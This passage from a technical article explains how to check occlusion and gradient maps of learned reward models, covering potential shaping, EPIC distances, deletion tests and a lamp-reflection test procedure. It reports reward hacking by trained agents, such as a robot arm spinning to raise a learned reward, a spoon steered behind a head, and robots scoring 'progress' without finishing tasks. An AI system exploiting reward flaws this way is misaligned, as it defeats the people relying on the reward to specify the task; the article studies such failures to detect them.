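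They first calculate how strongly the reward $R$ responds to a tiny change at each pixel of the image $x$:

$$G = \lVert \nabla_x R(x, c) \rVert_2$$

where $c$ is the prompt. One might expect large values at the objects that the prompt mentions. In practice they often fell on irrelevant areas such as the background. Yang and colleagues explain that the gradient shows where a change would raise the reward most, and those can be the parts that don't yet fit the prompt. They therefore turned the map upside down:

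$$S = \sigma\!\left( -\frac{G - \mathrm{median}(G)}{\tau \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(G)} \right)$$

MAD is the median distance of the values from their median, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the map. $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\tau$ sets the contrast. A pixel with the median gradient gets a credit of 0.5. If $\tau$ is 1, a pixel one MAD above the median gets 0.27 and a pixel one MAD below gets 0.73. Training then multiplies the update for each part of the image by that part's credit.

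On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, counts, colors and positions, the method reached 0.95 after 1,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800. The map is therefore useful for training, but these scores don't show that it correctly identifies what the reward depends on. The method also changes how it calculates the probability of each part of the image, which could account for some of the improvement.

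An occlusion map of the same reward could look very different. Suppose a cup adds 3 to the reward but is already so clear that a tiny change to it makes no difference. Its gradient is close to zero, so the credit map gives it a high value. Covering the cup lowers the reward by 3, so the two maps agree. A blank wall that has no effect on the reward also has a gradient close to zero, so the credit map gives it the same high value as the cup, while the occlusion map gives it 0. The credit map also has no sign, so it can't separate an object that raises the reward from one that lowers it. Its advantage is that it takes little compute, which matters because training requires a new map for every image the generator produces.

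## Does a region that changes the reward also change what an agent learns?

A region that changes the reward doesn't necessarily change what an agent learns, because an occlusion map shows what changes a single reward, while an agent learns from the total reward of everything it does. Michaud and colleagues found with Seaquest and the two-goal grid world that a learned reward can give very different numbers from the true one and still train a reasonable agent. They criticize interpretability methods for treating all changes in output as equally important. For example, multiplying every reward by a large positive constant can change the outputs greatly without affecting the best behavior. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly, yet it alters what the agent should do.

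### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that two kinds of change never affect which policy is best. One can multiply the reward by a positive constant, or add a term of the form

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before an action and $s'$ is the state after it. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Adding this term is called potential shaping. Any other added term can change the best policy in some environment.

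Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, because almost all of it cancels. Each state's potential is added when the agent enters that state and subtracted when it leaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write the total over $T$ steps as $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. With $\gamma$ below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the episode goes on. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

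Suppose a robot's reward model takes the image before an action and the image after it. Reaching the goal pays 1. The model also contains a shaping term for a lamp, with $\Phi = 5$ when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot reaches the goal with the lamp lit in both images, the reward is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5. Hiding things gives these results:

| What we hide | Reward | Signed change |
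|---|---|---|
| Goal, later image | −0.5 | +1 |
| Lamp, later image | −4 | +4.5 |
| Lamp, earlier image | 5.5 | −5 |
| Lamp, both images | 1 | −0.5 |

On a map of the later image, the lamp looks four and a half times as important as the goal. But suppose the robot starts in the dark and can either reach the goal in one step or switch on the lamp first. Going straight to the goal earns 1 with or without the lamp term, because the lamp stays dark. The table shows what the robot earns, after discounting, if it switches on the lamp first and leaves it on:

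| Step | Without the lamp term | With the lamp term |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch on the lamp | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2. Reach the goal | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| All later steps | 0 | −4.05 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The detour is worth 0.9 either way, so the best policy ignores the lamp.

If we remove the $-\Phi(s)$ term, the model adds 4.5 to the reward whenever the lamp is lit in the later image. Switching on the lamp first now earns 45.9, while going to the goal first and then switching on the lamp earns 41.5. This changes the best policy but not the map of the later image, where hiding the lamp still lowers the reward by 4.5 and hiding the goal still lowers it by 1. The difference shows up only in the earlier image, where hiding the lamp changes the shaped reward by −5 and the reward without $-\Phi(s)$ by 0.

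A model that takes two images therefore needs a signed map of each. Shaping is a plausible explanation if an object has opposite signs in the two maps and the change in the later image is $\gamma$ times as large as the change in the earlier one. This pattern must hold across many pairs of images.

In other kinds of reward model, shaping is less likely to explain why a region changes the reward without changing what the agent learns. A model that scores one image at a time has no access to the earlier state, so it can't subtract that state's potential. If it gives a higher reward when a lamp is lit, the agent has a reason to light the lamp. Shaping is possible when the input is a stack of game frames, because the stack includes earlier moments. With a model such as PickScore, the generator turns a prompt into a picture in a single step, so only a term that depends on the prompt alone can always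 be added without changing what the generator learns.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which an agent may never find. Ng and colleagues showed that a well-chosen potential can greatly shorten learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why for several learning algorithms. These algorithms estimate the future reward from each action in each state, called the Q-value. Adding shaping produces the same updates as starting with Q-values based on the potential. In the lamp example, the agent would start by overestimating lit rooms by 5, so it might spend a long time in them before it learned to ignore the lamp. If training stopped early, the lamp would have affected what the agent learned.

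Some researchers deliberately use explanations to shape rewards. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) spreads a language model's reward over the tokens of its answer according to how much each token contributed. Its proof that the best policy stays the same assumes that the contributions add up to the reward. The reward changes measured by occlusion generally don't, so the proof wouldn't cover shaping based on an occlusion map.

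### A small region that decides the outcome

Conversely, a region that barely changes the reward can change what an agent learns. Suppose a robot should put a cup on the right-hand shelf. The reward model gives 10 for the right-hand shelf and 9.9 for the left, but a reflection beside the left shelf adds 0.2, which brings the left shelf to 10.1. On an occlusion map of that image, the cup might have a value of 6 and the reflection only 0.2, so the reflection would be almost invisible even though it alone makes the wrong shelf score higher.

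If people's choices set the scale of these rewards, a gap of 0.1 means a 52% chance of preferring the left shelf. An agent that simply maximizes reward would choose it every time. In practice, many training methods penalize a policy for moving away from its initial behavior. Luo and colleagues use a known formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which can be written as

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau) \, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

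where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of a course of action $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the robot initially used both shelves equally often, the 0.1 gap would raise its use of the left shelf to 52% with $\beta = 1$, but to 88% with $\beta = 0.05$. The same faint spot on the map can therefore be trivial or serious depending on how hard the training pushes.

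### Simplifying the reward before mapping it

Jenner and Gleave remove shaping before they visualize a reward. They search for the potential that makes the reward simplest:

$$\min_\theta \; J\big( r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi_\theta(s') - \Phi_\theta(s) \big)$$

Here $a$ is the action, and $\Phi_\theta$ is a small neural network or, in a grid world, a table with one number per square. The cost $J$ is low when the reward is easy to read. One version of $J$ is the average size of the reward, which favors rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average difference between consecutive rewards, which favors smooth rewards. The method needs only the reward model's outputs.

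In the lamp example, the search could add a potential of −5 for a lit lamp. That cancels the lamp term and leaves a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so an occlusion map would show only the goal.

Jenner and Gleave tested this on a 10-by-10 grid world with a reward of 1 at one square. They disguised the reward by shaping it with potentials, either random or based on the distance to the goal, and the search recovered something close to the original. But a reward learned from demonstrations differed from the true reward by more than shaping could explain. In mountain car, a standard control task, the search made the learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. Jenner and Gleave attributed this noise to the learned models because the search had produced noise-free results from shaped versions of the true reward.

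None of these experiments used images. With images, the potential would itself be an image network, and the lamp would cancel only if covering it changed the outputs of the potential and the reward model in the same way. Suppose the potential has learned to detect a lit lamp by its glow on the wall. Covering the lamp would then leave the potential at −5, so the lamp would stay on the map, and the wall would appear there too. Training the potential on covered images as well as complete ones might prevent this.

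The objective would also need to change, because a reward that is usually zero can still depend on many parts of the image. For gradient maps, Jenner and Gleave suggest favoring sparse gradients instead of sparse rewards. The equivalent for occlusion would favor rewards that depend on few patches, but measuring this would require many extra runs of the reward model at every training step.

### A distance that ignores shaping

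Gleave and colleagues measure how far apart two rewards are while ignoring shaping and scale. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[ \gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S') \big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states drawn at random, and $A$ is an action drawn at random. Suppose half of all states have the lamp lit. For a step from one lit state to another, the lamp adds −0.5 to the reward itself and −2.475, +2.75 and +0.225 through the three averages, for a total of 0. The standard form therefore doesn't depend on the lamp.

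EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions, which are steps from one state to the next:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In a simulated maze, agents trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, with returns of −5.5 and −5.6 compared with −5.2. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, had returns of −27 and −31.

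Michaud and colleagues suggested EPIC as a starting point for better ways to interpret rewards, but no published study appears to have combined it with masking. One could hide the same object in every image, treat the result as a second reward function, and measure its distance from the original. Hiding the lamp everywhere would give a distance of 0. Hiding the goal would leave only reward shaping, which EPIC reduces to 0 everywhere. The correlation would then be undefined, but a real model would have some unrelated noise, so the distance would probably be about 0.71. EPIC usually requires the true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks, but this version would compare the learned reward only with a masked version of itself.

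The result would be one number per object for a whole set of images, not a map of a single image. The mask would have to hide the object in the images from both before and after each action, since hiding it in only one would remove only part of the shaping. With 1,000 sampled transitions and 1,000 random states for the averages, each masked object takes about 3 million reward calculations, which is feasible for a small game network but not for a large vision-language model.

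EPIC also combines states at random, so the robot may be on one side of the room before an action and on the other side after it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards can be inaccurate here because such transitions are unlike the training data. Masks would make the images even less like the training data. The paper's own distance, DARD, uses more realistic transitions.

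Using only realistic transitions can leave large gaps, though. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most transitions are missing, so the paper introduces a distance that is less affected by missing transitions.

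A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that an agent would behave differently. Gleave and colleagues compare two grid-world rewards with a distance of 0.27, one of which has a heavy penalty for falling off a cliff. The best policy is the same for both unless the agent can slip, in which case it should keep farther from the edge. STARC, a family of distances from 2024, provides upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss from training on the wrong reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that STARC needs estimates of future reward, which take much more computation.

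### Images that training has not reached yet

An occlusion map covers images one already has, but training can lead a policy into situations that none of them show. This happened in the simulated robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, whose reward models took numbers instead of images. The table gives percentages:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
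|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm reaches a target) | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding (spoon reaches a mouth) | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In Reacher, the policy that spun the arm received a total learned reward of 45.0, while the successful policy received 3.4. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The spinning arm reached speeds that were absent from that data.

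An effect on the reward that is too small to appear in an occlusion map can later become large. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward and the recordings reach a speed of 10. Speed then adds at most 0.1, so a map of those recordings would show almost nothing. If an agent reached a speed of 1,000, speed would add 10, which could outweigh everything else.

In most of the Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance, so it favored moving the spoon behind the person's head. The signed difference and the distance fit the recordings equally well, and an occlusion map would highlight the spoon and the mouth whichever one the reward used.

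EPIC has the same dependence on data. Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences and found that the resulting rewards were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned without noise, but farther from it on the states that agents later visited. Gleave and colleagues designed a maze reward that gives a higher reward for reaching a false goal than the real one. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on data from random movement, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert movement, which sometimes reached the false goal.

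Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed grid-world tasks in which a spurious cue coincides with success. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water is a sign of success, but an agent can produce it anywhere by standing still. Some learned rewards favored the spurious cue and others the real goal, depending on the random seed, so an occlusion map of one trained model may not apply to another.

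Vision-language models have similar problems. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that robots trained with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as the reward often found behavior that the models scored as progress but that didn't complete the task. One recurring error was giving moderate scores when objects were merely close together or well aligned.

#### When rare failures become common

Sometimes the initial policy already has the problem, and training makes it more frequent. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, the robot initially opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised both figures. The formula with $\beta$ explains how this can happen even if the model scores successes higher. If successes get 0.6, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and all other failures 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy has 28% successes, 21%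 wrong-drawer failures and 51% other failures. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common because they replace some of the many low-scoring failures.

Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training. A robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. They predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three cube placements. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that placement and didn't increase them in the other two.

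A map of a successful drawer attempt would probably highlight the middle drawer and look fine. Finding the fault would require mapping an attempt that opened the wrong drawer and comparing its reward with the rewards for the other failures. Such attempts are available before training, unlike images of a behavior the robot hasn't discovered.

Luo and colleagues also tested a repair that resembles occlusion. They re-rendered each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, then scored the new frames. This removes the evidence that the wrong drawer moved, without covering the drawer with a grey patch. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. When they ran the trained policies on a real robot, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared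 with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. The method requires re-rendering the scene, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with camera footage.

### Comparing whole courses of action

Another approach is to change the agent's actions instead of the image. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, take part of an agent's path and generate an alternative from the same starting point. The user sees both paths with their average rewards. For example, if a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user may guess that the reward penalizes swerving. Both paths consist of possible actions, so there is no fill that could affect the model's output.

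The researchers look for alternatives that score well on six criteria: a large difference in reward, similarity to the original path, novelty compared with earlier examples, a starting point where the choice of action matters, behavior that is plausible for a trained agent, and short length. Their best method uses a tree search and takes about 15 seconds per example. A faster method, which takes about 5 seconds, makes the agent deviate for a few steps and then lets its trained policy continue.

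One study tested examples from a tree search on a reward learned for a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for the human user. It learned from 800 pairs of paths, described by 46 handcrafted features, and then predicted the rewards of new paths. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. The network learned more from the tree search examples than from random ones, but the study covered only one learned reward and no human users.

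Short paths can also cause the lamp problem again. After one step, switching on the lamp has earned 4.5 and going to the goal has earned 1, so the lamp looks far better. We get the correct totals, 0.9 for the lamp and 1 for the goal, only if we follow both paths to the end and add up the discounted rewards. Short examples are easier to understand, but they are also more likely to make shaping look like a real incentive.

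## How can an occlusion map be checked?

An occlusion map can be wrong about what the reward depends on, for instance because the model reacted to the grey square used to cover part of the image. One can check for this by comparing the map with further outputs of the model. Even when the map is right, a reader may draw the wrong conclusion from it, such as that a reward that depends on a robot's gripper must be higher for good grasps. One can test such a conclusion by changing the scene and seeing whether the reward changes as predicted.

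An occlusion map can be correct even if it highlights regions a person would not pick, so comparing it with human choices is not enough. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) includes overlap with regions marked by experts among its recommended checks. But Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognize a car partly from the road, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower for highlighting the road. The Seaquest map that led Michaud and colleagues to the score display was correct but would have failed such a check.

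### Deletion and insertion

A more direct test hides or restores pixels in the order of importance given by the map. Deletion, as Petsiuk and colleagues define it, hides pixels from most to least important and records the output after each step. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts with a fully hidden or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. The output should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

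With a reward model, the score also depends on whether the map is signed. Take the earlier scene with a cup (+3), a gripper (+1), some clutter (−2) and an empty table (0). Here is the reward as deletion proceeds, with the region hidden at each step in brackets:

| Regions hidden | Order from the signed map | Order from the absolute map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| One | −1 (cup) | −1 (cup) |
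| Two | −2 (gripper) | 1 (clutter) |
| Three | −2 (table) | 0 (gripper) |
| Four | 0 (clutter) | 0 (table) |
| Average | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Both maps are correct and come from the same measurements, but the signed map gets the better deletion score. Deletion scores are also in units of reward, so they are useful for ranking maps of one model but not for comparing maps of two models.

The deletion and insertion tests also need a fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image for insertion, because an oval area restored on a plain background can look like a balloon. For deletion they used a constant color, because a good classifier can often still recognize what is under a small blur. A constant color lowers the output faster, but part of that drop may come from missingness bias.

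The deletion test is circular if it uses the same fill that was used to make the map. For example, a map made with a sliding black patch marks the regions where black squares lower the reward most. Deletion then puts black squares on those regions, so the reward will fall at the first step even if the model reacts only to the squares.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured how much the fill matters. They trained agents on four Atari games and compared five kinds of map on 1,000 frames from each game. The five were the sliding patch, RISE, LIME, the soft blur of Greydanus and colleagues, and SARFA, which isolates the effect on the agent's chosen action. They left out deletion because it is too similar to how these methods work. Here are some of their insertion scores for the agents' Q-values, which estimate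 future reward (higher is better):

| Map | Fill used for grading | Pac-Man | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch | Black | 3.08 | 5.65 | 1.01 |
| Random map | Black | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Black patch | Noise | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.70 |
| Grey patch | Noise | 2.98 | 3.54 | 0.07 |
| Random map | Noise | 0.85 | 0.88 | −1.10 |

The black patch did far better than a random map when the grading fill was black, but worse than a random map in two of these three games when the fill was noise. The grey patch had the best scores of any method with noise, but did about as badly as a random map with black. Blurring didn't solve the problem either. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 settings in search of ones that would do well with both fills and on both of the outputs they measured, but no method did.

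A map should be graded with at least one fill that was not used to make it. The choice between deletion and insertion is less clear. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the original image, while insertion starts from a black image unlike anything the model normally receives. The two can also favor different maps, so reporting both is safer than choosing one. In the same paper, a finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

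### Hiding regions while a robot works

Deletion and insertion are still the usual tests in 2026, though researchers now measure outputs that suit newer models. Yuan and colleagues track the likelihood of a vision-language model's original response as they remove or restore parts of the input. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) replace up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average pixel and measure perplexity, because accuracy is hard to define for free text.

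Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, applied the tests to a simulated robot that acts on what remains of the image. Their method maps a policy, not a reward model, using gradients and attention weights. Each time the robot takes a new camera image, they compute a new map, hide the top-ranked patches inside the vision encoder, and let the robot carry out its next 14 or 15 steps. They compared the method with AGVP, which averages attention weights, and with the same number of random patches. The table shows success rates in percent on two sets of tasks:

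| Test | Random patches | AGVP | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% visible | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 30% hidden | 80.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% visible | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |

If a map is good, the success rate should be low when its top patches are hidden and high when only those patches are visible. In these two tests, GRAF-VLA and AGVP both clearly beat random patches, but GRAF-VLA did better on Meta-World and AGVP on LIBERO. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned GRAF-VLA's settings on this kind of score, using other random seeds, but had not tuned AGVP's, which could explain some of the gap on Meta-World.

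They also measured how much hiding patches changed the robot's planned movements at a single moment, without letting it act on the masked image. AGVP did slightly better on this measure at most settings, even on Meta-World. A large change in the planned movement doesn't necessarily make the robot fail, just as a large change in reward doesn't necessarily change what an agent learns.

The random control may be too easy to beat. Random patches are scattered, so their neighbors reveal much of what they hide, while the top patches on a map tend to cluster on one object. A randomly placed connected region of the same size would be a fairer control. For a reward model, one could hide either the top-ranked region or a control region throughout a set of videos and compare how often each reverses the model's preference between two videos.

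### Retraining, random weights and planted cues

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much missingness bias can add to the drop in a model's accuracy on masked images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average color. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs masked the same way reached 63.53%.

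Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the pixels a map ranks highest in every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch, and measures how much accuracy they lose. Replacing the pixels chosen by a good map should reduce accuracy more than replacing random ones. Gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion maps.

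ROAR has a serious drawback for inspecting a reward model, because the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a driving reward depends on the dashboard's brake light, and the map correctly highlights the light. If we cover the light in all the training videos, a new reward model may learn to use the traffic ahead and be just as accurate. The correct map would then get a bad ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant information is a problem. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR scores partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or the map is, and warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

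In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a less demanding test, replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Huber and colleagues ran this test on their Atari maps, randomizing the layers one after another, starting from the output. Most maps changed a great deal, but the one based on Greydanus and colleagues' soft blur changed little when only the output layer was random. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference. The map changed little because its formula combines the changes in the outputs for all actions. When Huber and colleagues recorded only the chosen action, the map depended much more on the learned weights.

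A reward model with one output avoids that problem, but comparing its map with one made using random weights is still useful. For example, the comparison could show how much of the brightness at the ball and paddles in Brown and colleagues' map of Pong came from training. Passing the test proves little, though, since a map can depend on the learned weights and still be wrong.

In a planted-cue test, the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. They add a small symbol to the preferred image in most training pairs, train a reward model on the pairs, and check whether the map highlights the symbol. They also need to confirm that the model uses the symbol, by adding it to new images and removing it again. If the model doesn't use it, a map that doesn't highlight it may be correct. Greydanus and colleagues used a cue of this kind when they encoded an expert's moves at the top of Atari frames.

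Hooker and colleagues used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, so that they could test a ranking that was exactly backwards. Removing features in this order quickly lowered accuracy when the model was not retrained, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

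A symbol planted in one corner of an image is easy to detect. A harder test would plant the same symbol in two corners. A single patch should miss this cue because the uncovered copy is enough to produce the same reward. Another hard test would slightly brighten the whole image, which no patch can isolate. Success with planted cues shows which kinds of cue the method can find, but the map of another model could still miss some cues.

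### From a bright region to a conclusion

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used maps as evidence about a game-playing agent's behavior, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, the papers treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. For example, one was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could count against that.

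Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using three kinds of map. Jacobian maps are computed from gradients, perturbation maps by blurring one small area at a time, and object maps by detecting whole objects and masking them. They wrote each explanation in the same form: an object is bright on the map, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behavior. To test these explanations, they changed the game's state instead of painting over pixels. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set each object's position, so the game still drew each frame by its own rules.

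In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The first explanation, a popular one, was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as the bright tunnel on the map suggested. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included, and expected the tunnel to stay about equally bright. It became fainter when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as the tunnel itself. The test compared maps and did not measure where the agent aimed, so the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where they usually form.

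The second explanation was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, perhaps used the score to guide its route, since the score display was often as bright on the map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues made the display show random numbers, reset it repeatedly, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the display stayed about as bright as before. The map correctly showed that the agent used the score, but not how the agent used it or how much each change would harm its performance.

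The third explanation was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in Amidar, since enemies seemed to get brighter on the maps as they approached. In recorded play, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. The perturbation maps showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, although Atrey and colleagues describe it as no substantial correlation. When they changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations for the perturbation maps ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so being closer probably did not make enemies brighter.

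None of the three explanations held up as stated, and the researchers concluded that maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behavior. They chose their three examples because the behavior looked interesting or was already well known, and they tested agents trained with only one algorithm, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the 46 published claims.

### A theorem about attribution scores

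In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what attribution methods can reveal if they are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

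Suppose someone uses such a score to decide between two possibilities, for example whether slightly increasing a feature raises the output or lowers it. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second possibility when it is true, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is true. In the worst case over all the models in question,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

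A coin flip does equally well. The theorem assumes that the models can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks usually can, and that the baseline includes values outside the small range of interest.

Two models can give a feature the same attribution score even if they respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose a reward depends only on a lamp's brightness, which is 0.5 in the current image. In model A, the reward rises steadily from 0 at black to 2 at full brightness. In model B, it rises from 0 at black to a peak of 1.5 at a brightness of 0.25, then falls, passing 1 at 0.5. Both models give the current image a reward of 1 and a black lamp a reward of 0, so any complete method with a black baseline gives the lamp a score of 1. Making the lamp slightly brighter raises the reward in A and lowers it in B.

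The theorem doesn't cover plain occlusion, which isn't complete. Even so, a black patch over the lamp lowers the reward by 1 in both models, so the occlusion map can't distinguish them either. The map correctly shows the effect of replacing the lamp with black, but finding the effect of making the lamp brighter requires a separate test.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME were also close to random guessing on the three image datasets, but these tests treated single pixels as features and provide little evidence about larger regions. The researchers suggest instead running the model many times on the changes of interest. For a watermark of 10 pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change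 in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. Testing one specific hypothesis usually takes far fewer runs, because it doesn't require searching through every possible change.

### A procedure for reward models

Suppose a robot has to switch on a lamp, and an occlusion map of its reward is bright at the lamp's reflection in a window. We suspect that the reward model has learned to detect the reflection instead of the lamp. We can test this in four steps, each of which takes more work than the one before.

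We can check an occlusion map by repeating it with several fills and patch sizes. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) found that some robot agents confused a blurred patch with their target, so the researchers filled the patch from an average of many frames instead. Our fills could include that average and grey. We should also put a control patch on a blank wall and record the size, stride and fill of every map. If the window is bright at every setting and the wall is not, the result doesn't depend on a single fill or patch size, but it could still come from a fault that all the fills share. A dark region may still be relevant, since another region may substitute for it when it is covered.

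**2. The hypothesis should be one that could fail.** A testable version of "the model focuses on the window" is that the reward will be higher for a photograph with a glowing window and an unlit lamp than for one with a lit lamp and no reflection. If the model detects the lamp itself, the order should be the opposite. Without a prediction like this, the explanation would fit any result. We should also decide in advance how many scenes to test and how large a difference would count.

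**3. We can make a realistic change to the scene.** We could photograph the room with the lamp off and a flashlight shining at the window, then with the lamp on and a non-reflective sheet covering the glass. These photographs contain no fill, so missingness bias can't explain the result. If the reward follows the reflection in most of, say, 20 rooms, the model doesn't depend only on the lamp. If it follows the lamp, our conclusion was wrong, even if the original map was accurate. Michaud and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they removed the score from Seaquest.

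The change should affect as little else as possible. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally changes something else that matters. For example, the flashlight might brighten the whole room, and the reward might depend on the room's brightness. Shining the flashlight at a bare wall instead would test this.

**4. Policy training, if possible.** The reflection may affect the reward without affecting what the robot learns, as with potential-based shaping. We therefore train several policies on the learned reward and several on a trusted one, such as a sensor that detects whether the lamp is on. If only the policies trained on the learned reward learn to produce reflections without switching on the lamp, we can conclude that the cue is not harmless, and a general failure of the training algorithm is an unlikely explanation. If neither group does, we can conclude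 only that this amount of training from this starting policy does not reliably cause the problem.

When training is too expensive, we can score a few hundred recorded attempts, keep the top tenth, and count how many have a reflection but no lit lamp. If such attempts are more common in the top tenth than in the full set, selecting for this reward already favors the wrong behavior. If they aren't, we can conclude much less, because the recordings may not include any such attempts.
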